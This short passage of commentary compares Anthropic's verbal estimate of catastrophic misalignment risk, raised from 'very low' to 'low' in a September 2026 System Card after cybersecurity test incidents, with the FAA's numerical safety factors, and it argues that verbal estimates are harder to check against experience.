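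Giving a verbal estimate is more honest than giving a precise factor with no data behind it, and Anthropic revises its estimates. The System Card of September 2026 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. But the FAA's factor for a full-scale test comes with a stated chance of early cracking, and later experience can show that figure to be wrong. It is much harder to tell from experience whether a risk described as "low" was ten times higher than Anthropic thought.
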